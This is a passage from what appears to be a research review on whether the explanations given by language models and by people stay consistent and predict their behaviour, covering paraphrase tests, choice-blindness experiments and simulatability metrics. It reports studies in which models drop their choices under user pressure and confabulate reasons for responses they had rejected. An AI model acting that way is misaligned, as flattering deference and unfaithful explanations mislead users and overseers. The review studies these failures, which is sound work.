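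Even the day-to-day changes within one simulated person have to come from the prompt. In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) gave models stories about six working days in the lives of 300 invented employees and asked the models to rate each employee's engagement, creativity, trust and sense of safety at the end of each day. In 26 of 34 models, the balance between lasting differences among employees and daily changes within each one was close to the human balance, partly because Vaid and Whillans had built figures from human data into the personas. When the models rated the same stories again, the results were nearly identical (reliability 0.97). The employees' moods followed the day's events much more weakly than people's do, with correlations of around 0.05 instead of 0.20 to 0.70.

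Nearly all of this evidence is about ratings, estimates and choices. For stated reasons, it is harder to tell whether resampling is more like re-asking one person or polling many, because people's reasons depend less on lasting differences between individuals. On a scale from 0 (the overlap expected between strangers) to 1 (full repetition), the Irish voters' repeated answers scored only about a quarter. On a similar scale from 0 (the similarity between different models) to 1 (a perfect match), DeepSeek's explanations in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* scored about a seventh. These scores can't be ranked, because rewording lowered DeepSeek's score but not the voters'. But in both cases, asking the same respondent again produced reasons only somewhat more alike than asking a different one. A seven-to-three split in a model's verdicts is therefore better evidence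 of inconsistency than a seven-to-three split in the reasons it gives for a single verdict. People also vary their reasons in this way when they have several and mention whichever comes to mind.

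## How rewording and reframing change a model's reasons

When a model gives different reasons after a rewording, whether that is a fault depends on what the rewording changed.

### Which changes should matter

Relabeling or reordering the same options gives a model no grounds for answering differently. But in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral answers shifted when "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about these models' moral preferences do not hold up.

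Other changes should affect a model's reasons. If a man asks whether he was wrong to lose his temper and adds that he has done it before, a model can reasonably blame him more and cite the pattern. A new audience can also justify new reasons. A doctor might cite a blood test when explaining a diagnosis to a colleague and symptoms when explaining it to the patient, without contradicting herself. A model that gave stock reasons for everything would pass any paraphrase test, as the models in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* nearly would have.

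Many changes are harder to classify as mistaken or justified. On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, a man described trying to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of four models then switched to blaming him, and Claude 3.7 called him "paternalistic". His behaviour towards his girlfriend was the same in both versions, which suggests the switch was a mistake, but his seeing nothing wrong with it could be a good reason to judge him more harshly, because he may be more likely to do it again.

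Researchers use the word "paraphrase" loosely. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o to write "paraphrases" of moral dilemmas that kept the story but deliberately shifted the emphasis from one value to another. A model may be right to give different reasons for such versions.

### Explanations that contradict each other

Early research looked for outright contradictions. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, tested a small neural network that judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained why. Given a caption about a man snowboarding, it correctly judged that "A guy is outside in the snow" followed, because "Snowboarding is done outside." But it judged that "The guy is outside" contradicted the same caption, because "Snowboarding is not done outside."

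To find such cases, Camburu and colleagues took one of the network's explanations and wrote its opposite, for example by deleting "not". A second network then proposed a sentence that might elicit the opposite explanation, and they tried it on the first. Starting from 9,824 test items, they found an estimated 443 distinct contradictions, a success rate of about 4.5%. They found none when they searched by hand, so an ordinary user would rarely have seen one.

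The new sentences had to be realistic but could differ in meaning from the old ones. The contradictions are still errors, because snowboarding can't both be and not be an outdoor activity. But Camburu and colleagues point out that both explanations could be faithful if the network processed the two inputs differently.

Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, found a case much closer to a true paraphrase. One model explained that a dirt bike is a motorbike when given the sentence "A man is on a motorbike", but that a dirt bike is not a motorbike when given "The man is riding a motorbike." Their improved search found contradictions on 12.9% of test items, compared with 2.2% for the older search on the same model, so such rates depend heavily on how hard researchers look. Of two models that answered common-sense questions, the one whose explanations people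 rated higher also contradicted itself more often.

Those networks were tiny by current standards. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (2025) cites later work in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 contradicted themselves when questions were paraphrased. More recent models seem fairly steady in their verdicts, at least on simple moral paraphrases. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten scenarios, each worded two ways. With thinking mode on or off, every model gave the same verdict for both wordings in at least nine of the ten scenarios, though ten is too few to estimate a precise rate. Outside ethics, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models often answer one version of a question correctly and an equivalent version incorrectly. Neither 2026 study compared the models' reasons.

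### Moral judgments told in another way

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the largest of these moral tests, with 2,939 forum posts and four models: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. They tried the last three changes in the table on only 100 unaltered posts.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A surface detail, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| First-person account without the forum's vocabulary | 21.3% |
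| Third-person account | 27.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the post | 55.0% |

They regard the 7.5% as noise because the models disagreed with themselves on 8.3% of unchanged posts. But the 8.3% includes every post on which any of three runs differed, while the 7.5% compares one new run with the majority verdict. If a model is choosing between two verdicts, a fourth run on an unchanged post would differ from the majority only a third to two-thirds as often, or on roughly 3% to 6% of posts. Surface edits therefore probably had a small effect beyond noise. Some of the edits also weren't trivial. One removed a woman's height, age and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict.

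The retellings had a much larger effect, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that changing the narrator can subtly alter who seems responsible. A reader may also discount a first-person account because the narrator has an interest in looking good. Asking for the explanation first adds nothing to the story, so its effect is harder to defend.

When models saw just the post, without instructions, they tended to offer support and practical advice, so they blamed the narrator in only 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% when they had to give a verdict first. Another model had to sort the free-form replies into verdicts, which adds some error.

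None of this shows directly whether the reasons changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted confident words such as "clearly" and hesitant ones such as "perhaps" in the explanations, but did not compare the explanations' content. Third-person accounts shifted the balance towards confidence by 0.082 words per 100, or about one word in 1,200. This weakly supports their view that the explanations are rationalisations that follow the verdict.

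Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, compared the content of models' replies. They asked three small open models about four scenarios, each with three questions that appealed to duty, three that appealed to outcomes and three that appealed to character. Software and human annotators translated the replies into logical statements and looked for conflicts between them. Of the 36 pairs of replies for each approach, nine conflicted for duty (25%), seven for outcomes (19%) and three for character (8%). The highest rate for a single scenario was seven of nine pairs (78%), for the duty versions of a question about lying to a mother with dementia.

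That 78% is probably too high. In one version, Llama was asked whether lying to the mother is morally correct, with the suggestion that it breaks a universal duty. In another, it was asked whether telling her the truth is morally correct, with the suggestion that this puts a rule above her welfare. These questions are about opposite actions, so they aren't paraphrases. Llama's first reply was that the answer depends on "motivations and consequences", and its second was that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Most readers would find these replies compatible, but Nokhiz and colleagues count them as a conflict. They also didn't repeat any prompt unchanged, so some of the conflicts may be ordinary run-to-run variation.

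A model that is consistent under one kind of change may not be consistent under another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments that it scored itself. Training made it hold its position more firmly when the order of presentation changed, but also made it accept a question's framing 4.3 percentage points more often. When each conflict was told from both sides, the share in which the model sided with the storyteller both times barely changed, from 45.3% to 44.0%. Putting four carefully chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt lowered that share to 26.8%.

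### One decision explained under three prompts

Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B do this on ten datasets with three kinds of prompt. One gave only instructions, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third included ten worked examples.

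The models explained each decision in two ways. They scored how much each field, such as price or model name, had contributed, and they proposed an edit to the records that would reverse the decision. Teofili and colleagues compared the rankings of fields using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of fields in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

The rankings agreed only weakly across prompts. Tau was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.6 means that two prompts put 80% of pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0 means they do so for 50%, as expected by chance.

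The proposed edits were sometimes very similar, but their similarity varied widely between datasets and prompts. The score may overstate this similarity because it compares the words in the edited records, and two edits that change different fields still share the text that neither changed.

Chance variation probably doesn't explain the weak agreement on rankings. The study ran everything five times at temperature 0, and its overall scores varied by less than 5%, though individual explanations could have varied more than the averages. A better objection is that the three prompts differ in more than wording. Ten worked examples show a model which fields to treat as important, so it might reasonably rank the fields differently after reading the examples.

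Asking for scores at a different level of detail also changed the rankings. When models scored individual words instead of whole fields, the average word scores often implied a ranking of fields almost unrelated to the one the models had given directly. Averaging explains some of this, because it dilutes the score of a single decisive word in a long field. Even the rankings from a method that calculates importance by altering the records and observing how the decision changes agreed only modestly across the two levels, with an average tau from 0.15 to 0.35 depending on the model.

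Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had arrived at their scores. Claude described the same rule of thumb for all 20 decisions. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run a formal algorithm, but sometimes said its numbers were "illustrative placeholders". The scores may shift with the prompt because no fixed procedure produces them.

### Reports of a state instead of reasons for a choice

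*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* instead tests models' reports of their current state. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new demand. With each action, they also had to describe their state and rate its unpleasantness from 1 to 7.

In half of the main runs, the models could use a tool that supposedly cleared "accumulated state" and returned them to a baseline. In the other half, they had a neutral tool for checking that the system was working. Neither tool affected the task, which no model completed.

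| Model | Change in rating after the relief tool | Change in rating after the neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after the models used the relief tool. The models chose when to use it, perhaps when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway, so the comparison with the neutral tool is more informative. By that comparison, the framing lowered ratings by about 0.87 points. The tool's description alone was enough to produce the drop. When the models were told to ignore such language, ratings still fell in Gemini and Grok, while Claude stopped using the tool.

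The result shows that what a model writes about itself can follow the language of its prompt, going from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic", while its progress on the task stays the same. It also shows that tests of reasons need a neutral control. But these words report a state rather than a reason for a choice, so the result doesn't show that a model would explain a loan decision differently if someone described the loan in warmer terms.

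The framing may also not be the only thing that changed. The tool's description made a false claim about the model's internal processing, which the model may have been unable to check. The study compares this to a placebo. A patient who feels less pain after taking a sugar pill, and says so, is reporting accurately.

### People given the same wording

The fairest way to compare people and models is to give both the same change of wording. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared their answers this way in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. Most of the models they tested leaned towards "no" in moral dilemmas, so the phrasing of a question could change the decision even when the physical action was the same. A model with this bias might answer "no" both to "Should I report my colleague?" and to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" The 490 people in the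 study did not show this bias. Both groups preferred inaction to action, but the models' preference was stronger.

People are sensitive to other features of a question. The Irish voters named far more reasons when they had a list to tick, a change fairly similar to the format changes in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study. The experiment on communist reporters is more like changing what a model reads before the question than like paraphrasing the question, because the earlier question about American reporters brought a principle of fairness to mind.

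Some well-known "framing" effects involve different acts. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5 answered the same dilemmas with a yes or no and a written justification. The models reproduced the human tendency to accept a sacrifice more readily when it is impersonal, as when someone diverts a trolley instead of pushing a man in front of it. Pushing a man and diverting a trolley are different acts, so people and models can reasonably give different reasons for the two cases.

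*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet exactly the same wording, options and rating scale that earlier studies had given people. This makes the two sets of answers comparable, but doesn't show how rewording would affect people's reasons.

None of these studies gave people and models the same paraphrases and compared their reasons. A researcher could do so by randomly assigning each wording to a separate group of people and a separate set of model runs, and comparing how often each reason category appears. Each person would see only one wording, so they could not repeat an answer they remembered giving to another.

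## Reasons given for a choice that was never made

Researchers usually can't tell whether a stated reason is false, because they don't know what led to the choice. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden got around this by handing people an option they had just rejected and asking why they had chosen it. The psychologists called the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness".

### The face experiment

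Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, told 120 people that the study was about facial attractiveness. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid both pictures face down and slid one across the table. In some rounds, he also asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice.

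Each participant saw 15 pairs of photographs. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a card with the other woman's face behind each photograph. He slid the hidden card across and covered the original with his sleeve, so the participant picked up the face they had rejected.

Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. In interviews afterward, the researchers described the trick and let anyone who had suspected it point out the swapped pictures. Including these later reports, even from people who also pointed to pictures that had not been swapped, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to look instead of two or five seconds, but even then, with dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27% at the time.

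People who missed a swap did not always give a false reason. Some explanations fitted only the face they had not chosen, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman cited the dark hair of the woman in the swapped picture. Others fitted only the original choice, as when someone praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Many, such as a remark about the woman's nose, could have applied to either face.

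### Comparing reasons for real and swapped choices

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, repeated the experiment with 80 people to find out whether reasons for swapped choices sound different from reasons for real ones. After removing the swaps that people noticed (27.5%) and some unusable recordings, they had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. Some explanations were short, averaging 20 words. Others, where the experimenter encouraged people to talk for up to a minute, averaged 97.

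The researchers compared explanations of real and swapped choices on more than 30 measures, including hedging, pauses, laughter and word length. They found two differences, both in the long explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words for real choices and 7.8% for swapped ones, and positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7% respectively. With so many measures, two such differences could easily arise by chance, and neither appeared in the 2005 explanations. The same methods found more than 20 differences between men's and women's explanations, so they could detect some differences.

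This could mean that people also make up reasons for their real choices, based on whatever they see in front of them. Johansson and colleagues treat that as a hypothesis for further tests, and their evidence for it is fairly weak because wording is a poor guide to truth. They cite research in which software looking for similar features could tell deliberate lies from true statements only about 60% to 65% of the time. If even lies sound much like the truth, sincere mistakes probably do too, so true reasons for real choices could sound just like invented reasons for swapped ones.

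### Whether the effect of a swap lasts

*From change blindness to choice blindness* reports that people whose chosen picture was swapped for another often later remembered the replacement as the one they had chosen.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether a swap could also change people's opinions. They had 140 people rate 12 policy proposals on a tablet, such as having the Swedish state take over schools from local authorities. The tablet then showed each person four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Everyone had to say whether they agreed with these proposals, and half also had to explain why. They could correct any answer that looked wrong, but they accepted 52% of the reversed answers. In a repeat with 232 people, participants accepted 50%.

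Participants rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later. The table shows how far, on a 100-point scale, their opinions had moved towards the false answer. It covers only the reversals that participants accepted and uses the combined estimates from both experiments.

| What people did with the false answer | Shift minutes later | Shift a week later |
|---|---|---|
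| Confirmed it | 20 points | 10 points |
| Confirmed it and gave reasons | 30 points | 20 points |

These figures probably overstate the effect of the swap, because people were more likely to accept a reversal when they were less sure of their opinion. Comparing all the reversed answers, including those people corrected, with the untouched ones is fairer, because the tablet chose at random which answers to reverse. The reversal moved opinions by 12 or 13 points within minutes in this comparison. A modest effect remained after a week, about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

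Giving reasons may have strengthened the effect, but this is less certain. Across all the reversed answers, giving reasons added only about 3 points in each experiment, which could be due to chance. People who spent longer justifying an answer they had accepted also didn't shift more.

Strandberg and colleagues think the change lasts because people work out their opinions partly from what they believe they have said before, much as they would work out someone else's. A person who accepts a false answer has two records of their opinion, their own memory and the false answer on the tablet. Their next answer should fall between the two. Minutes later, the average answer was about halfway between them.

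### How an invented reason can become consistent

The researchers retested only opinions, but the same process could make an invented reason stable. Suppose a woman opposes the state takeover of schools because she trusts her local council. The tablet wrongly shows that she supported it, and she explains that answer by saying every school deserves equal funding. She remembers saying this, comes to support the takeover, and gives the same reason a week later.

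A researcher who compared her two explanations would find them consistent. By the time she gives the second, equal funding may be why she supports the takeover, but it had nothing to do with her original answer.

An invented reason may not last, though. Strandberg and colleagues describe an earlier study of faces in which swaps changed people's preferences at first but had no effect a week later.

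### Swapping chatbot responses

Companies train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people making such choices would notice if the response they had rejected was presented as the one they had chosen. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs. After four of their choices, the next page showed only the rejected response, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." They then had to write why they had preferred it.

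They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. Language models sorted the explanations by what each one referred to, and Wu had the results checked by hand.

| What the explanation referred to | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |
| The response the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The response shown in its place | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either | 71 | 35.5% |

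One participant chose a response that explained Lucifer's name, "morning star", by linking him with Venus. The page then showed a response that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

People didn't object to 91% of the swaps, but only 21% of the explanations were clearly based on the wrong response. More than a third fitted the response the person had actually chosen. Wu takes these as signs of implicit memory. A simpler possibility is that people remembered their reason and wrote it down without reading the page closely, so they missed the swap but still knew why they had made their choice.

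### What the human results show about ordinary reasons

The 2006 study alone doesn't show that people are generally unaware of their own reasons. In a commentary published with it, the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that few people care which of two faces is more attractive, and suggested testing moral decisions instead. Later studies reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, and people accepted more than half of the reversals. Strandberg's *The malleability of political attitudes* describes studies conducted close to real elections, and *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends the method to investments and pensions.

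These studies only partly answer the objection, because answering a survey doesn't commit people to anything. People are evidently harder to fool about opinions they hold firmly. In Strandberg and colleagues' first experiment, their average confidence was 70 out of 100 for the answers they corrected and 56 for the ones they accepted.

In the 2005 experiment, people noticed swaps of dissimilar faces no more often than swaps of similar ones, which suggests that they don't miss swaps just because the options are too similar. Johansson and colleagues also describe a supermarket study in which shoppers chose between two jams or two teas and then tried their choice again, after the researchers had secretly switched the contents. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed fewer than half.

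But people can easily tell two options apart and still find them almost equally appealing, so getting the wrong one hardly matters to them. This may be true in Wu's experiment too. Participants agreed with earlier annotators' choices only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so many may have had no strong preference.

Moore and Haggard also suspected that some participants noticed the swap but were reluctant to tell the experimenter. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews after the 2005 experiment had ruled this out. Of the participants who had reported no swaps, 84% said they would have noticed one, which would be an odd thing to say if they had noticed one and kept quiet. Reluctance to tell the experimenter also doesn't easily explain why people's political opinions were still different a week later.

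Wu's results suggest that some people notice the swap but don't mention it. Eleven participants objected at least once, and another nine never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu also cites a 2025 study in which changes in pupil size suggested that people sometimes register a swap without reporting it. Counting only objections therefore probably exaggerates how common choice blindness is.

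Even without these problems, the experiments would show only that people can sincerely give a false reason, and would not measure how often they do so when nobody has tricked them. In their reply to Moore and Haggard, Johansson and colleagues claim only that introspection about some decisions may sometimes be confabulation.

### Telling models that they chose the other response

Wu also tested 15 language models on 200 pairs of responses. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini, all weaker than today's leading models. Each model chose a response and explained why, then received one of three follow-up messages:

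- **False report:** The user said that the model had preferred the response it had rejected, and asked it to elaborate.
- **Open pressure:** The user stated the model's choice correctly, but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider.
- **Control:** The user stated the choice correctly, in the same friendly words as the false report. This checks whether a model changes its choice just because someone asks again.

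Nine models accepted the false report at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. Under open pressure, the median model gave up its choice in 91.4% of cases. This median covers only 13 models because a coding error had mixed the false report with the pressure for the other two.

Models accepted more false reports when their first choice differed from the human annotators' choice. Wu treats such choices as weak preferences, although a model can disagree with people and still strongly favour one response.

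Wu classified the models' replies only by whether they accepted the user's claim, so there is little evidence about how their reasons changed. The one published example comes from DeepSeek-V3, which caught 99 of 100 false reports in a pilot test. It first chose Response B, saying that B tried to move towards a solution and that Response A was unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred A, it praised A as clear and relevant and called B a confusing tangent, without acknowledging the change.

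### Blindness or deference

DeepSeek-V3's first explanation was still in its context when the model contradicted it. The context also held its original answer and both responses, and the only error was in what the user said about them. The model just had to compare two pieces of text to catch that error, whereas a person in the face experiment is holding the wrong picture and has only a memory of their choice to check it against.

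Wu therefore also tried the false report after models had given only their choice, without reasons. Four models accepted it significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models caught nearly every false report, with or without reasons. Wu concludes that some models detect the error by comparing the user's claim with their earlier reasoning, not by monitoring their own choices. But DeepSeek-R1 could still see which response it had picked, and may have either overlooked this or gone along with the user.

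The open-pressure condition separates deference from blindness because the user reports the model's choice correctly, leaving no error for the model to miss. If a model switches more often than in the control, it is deferring to the user's opinion. Most of the models corrected false reports but gave in to open pressure, so losing track of their choice doesn't explain why they gave in.

This doesn't explain why some models accepted the false report. A model might fail to check its earlier answer, or it might notice the conflict and accept the report anyway to be agreeable. People may do the same with an experimenter, but they don't have a written record of their choice in front of them.

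Editing the model's own first answer from "B" to "A", and then asking why it chose A, would match the card trick more closely. The user would then have made no false claim for the model to defer to. But if the first answer contained no reasons, the model would have no other record of its original choice, and could detect the swap only by judging the responses again and preferring B. A person can also remember what they chose, as many of Wu's participants seem to have done even when they didn't object.

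## How to test whether an explanation predicts behaviour

Swapping someone's choice can expose a false reason only in a staged experiment. For an ordinary decision, a researcher can use the stated reason to predict what the person or model will do in similar cases, then check the prediction. This tests the explanation's counterfactual simulatability, which is the degree to which it lets an observer predict its author's answers on related inputs.

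### The test step by step

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, illustrate the test with a question about birds:

1. A model says that eagles can fly, because all birds can fly. The researcher records the answer and the explanation.
2. The researcher writes a related question, such as whether penguins can fly.
3. An observer, who may be a person or another model, reads the explanation and predicts that the model will say yes.
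4. The researcher asks the model about penguins and compares its answer with the prediction.

If the model says that penguins can't fly, its answer is correct, but its explanation has misled the observer about how it would answer. An explanation can also pass the test by describing a foolish rule. *Self-CTRL* gives the example of a model that says it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". If the model followed this rule, anyone who knew it could predict the refusals.

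The model has to answer the related question in a fresh context, without its earlier explanation. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave a model its earlier explanation along with the new input, and the model's output followed the explanation perfectly. People can't forget an explanation on request, so a manager who has just said that he hires for experience may pick the experienced candidate next time to look consistent. Collecting all of a person's decisions before asking for reasons is safer, though the person may then tailor the reason to fit the decisions.

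### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, because bacon is pork and people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. But it also said that pork belly is not hard to find there, although its explanation would lead a reader to expect the opposite.

To score such explanations, Chen and colleagues had language models write ten related questions for each one. A related question is simulatable if an observer can infer the model's answer from the explanation. The Casablanca explanation implies an answer about pork belly, but not about whether the city has good dentists. About 59% of the related questions were simulatable, and both of the study's measures use only those:

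precision = simulatable questions that the model answers as the observer inferred ÷ all simulatable questions

generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of simulatable questions

If six of the ten questions are simulatable and the model answers five of them as inferred, precision is 5/6, or 83%.

One way to measure how similar two questions are is to calculate the proportion of their distinct words that they share, ignoring words such as "is" and "to". "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of six distinct words. If these were the only simulatable questions, generality would be 0.5. An explanation that people don't eat meat would score higher because it applies to more varied questions, even though it is false.

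Observers can disagree about what an explanation implies. One model compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans to explain why monkeys don't outlive humans. Some annotators thought this showed how the model would answer a question about turtles and sharks. Others objected that the explanation didn't include either animal's lifespan. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to infer an answer only if the explanation entailed it, using common knowledge to fill gaps. By that rule, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can. A model that classified pigs as non-omnivores would lose a point for answering that pigs can't, even though it had applied its explanation consistently.

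Even with this rule, annotators agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.504), and GPT-4 agreed with them about as well (0.486). Chen and colleagues also forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected. Precision was 83.4% for normal explanations and 38.2% for forced ones, which is below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. The score can therefore separate terrible explanations from ordinary ones, but that is a fairly easy test. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

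Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation (a correlation of 0.012), so a reader who finds an explanation plausible has little evidence that it is precise. People did agree somewhat about which explanations were plausible, with their ratings correlating with one another at 0.388.

### What the explanation adds

An explanation can score high on precision even if the observer could have made the same predictions without it. This is a problem in Limpijankit and colleagues' own study. To test open-ended answers, they split each explanation into separate points and checked how many appeared in the model's next output. GPT-4 Turbo's explanations of how it summarises news, such as that a summary should include the key event, scored 0.81 when written before the summary and 0.89 when written after it. They conclude that the explanations help people predict the summaries,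 but almost any summary of a news story mentions the key event, and nobody in the study made predictions without an explanation.

The remedy is to have the observer predict twice. In Mayne and colleagues' version, the observer predicts first from the original question, the model's answer and the related question, and then again with the explanation added.

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

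A gain of 10 points is harder to achieve when the observer is already right 85% of the time than when the observer is right half the time. Without the explanation, the observer's error rate is 1 − accuracy, and no explanation can raise accuracy by more than that. Dividing the gain by this maximum gives the normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (with − without) ÷ (1 − without)

An observer who is right 80% of the time with an explanation may have gained a lot from it, or been misled by it:

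| Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 30 points | 0.60 |
| 70% | 80% | 10 points | 0.33 |
| 79% | 80% | 1 point | 0.05 |
| 85% | 80% | −5 points | −0.33 |

High baselines are common. Mayne and colleagues' observers correctly predicted 64% to 75% of answers without an explanation, depending on the model. NSG also becomes unstable as the baseline rises. At a baseline of 95% on 100 questions, one extra correct prediction raises NSG by 0.2.

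Explanations can improve predictions on average and still often mislead people. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) score an explanation +1 if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one and −1 if it does the reverse, then average the scores to get the gain. The gain is 10 points whether explanations help in 12% of cases and harm in 2%, or help in 30% and harm in 20%, but the second set would mislead people ten times as often.

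In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) describe an explanation that made an observer's prediction worse. A model explained that El Temür had supposedly poisoned a man called Kusala after a banquet with Tugh Temür. The related question was who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür. Before seeing the explanation, the observer guessed that the model would answer El Temür. After reading it, the observer reasonably predicted that the model would find no answer in the passage, but the model did answer El Temür.

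### The answer ceiling

An NSG of 1 requires perfect prediction, which is impossible if the model doesn't always give the same answer. Suppose it says yes to a question in 90% of runs. The best an observer can do is predict yes and be right 90% of the time. If the usual answer to another question appears in only 60% of runs, no observer can be right more than 60% of the time. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the answer ceiling is

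½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0.60 = 0.75

If observers are right 60% of the time without the explanation, the greatest possible NSG is

(0.75 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

An explanation that raises accuracy to 69% then has an NSG of only 0.225, which is still 60% of the highest NSG any explanation could achieve.

Researchers can estimate the ceiling by resampling. They run each related question many times, record the most common answer's share of the runs, and average these shares across the questions. Mayne and colleagues did this for two models and concluded that unstable answers caused only a minority of the failures. Too few runs make the ceiling look too high. If a model is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, three runs will either split two to one or all agree, so the most common answer's share will average 75%, although the true ceiling is 50%.

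Researchers can rarely ask a person the same question dozens of times, but a single retest is enough to give a range for the ceiling. In the example above, two runs agree 82% of the time on the steadier questions (0.9² + 0.1²) and 52% of the time on the others (0.6² + 0.4²), or 67% overall. For yes-or-no questions with an agreement rate of a, the ceiling must lie between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) ÷ 2, here 67% and 79%. This assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on the first. A person who remembers an answer and repeats it will seem more predictable than they are.

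Karvonen and colleagues avoid much of this noise by asking observers about rates instead of single answers. The observer predicts whether an edit to the prompt would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers measure the rate over 30 responses to each version of the prompt. They count a change of at least 50 points as a yes and a change of at most 15 as a no, and leave out everything in between. Leaving out this range is useful because chance alone gives the difference between two such rates a standard deviation of up to 13 points. Renaming the inputs of randomNum, which nearly eliminated Gemma's mistake, is a clear yes. Karvonen and colleagues don't know the best score an observer could get on their test, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

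Predicting rates would also help to test explanations that admit uncertainty. In one of Mayne and colleagues' dilemmas, five people died whichever option GPT-5.2 chose, and it said that it had picked one "arbitrarily". If that was true, no observer could reliably predict a single answer, and an honest explanation would look useless. A fairer test would have the observer predict how often the model picks each option and compare the prediction with the model's choices over many runs.

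### Steady reasons that predict nothing

A lender who always says "I considered the application as a whole" would score perfectly on a retest. But the statement doesn't help an observer predict what the lender would decide if the applicant earned less, so its gain is zero.

Stated reasons can vary between runs and still predict behaviour well. If a model cites low income in one run and high debt in another, and both affected its decision, each explanation helps an observer predict the model's decisions in different related cases. Mayne and colleagues collected one explanation for each answer, so their scores describe explanations on average and don't measure how much the gain varies between explanations of the same answer. A researcher could measure this by sampling several explanations of the same answer and calculating the gain for each.

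### Choosing the related questions

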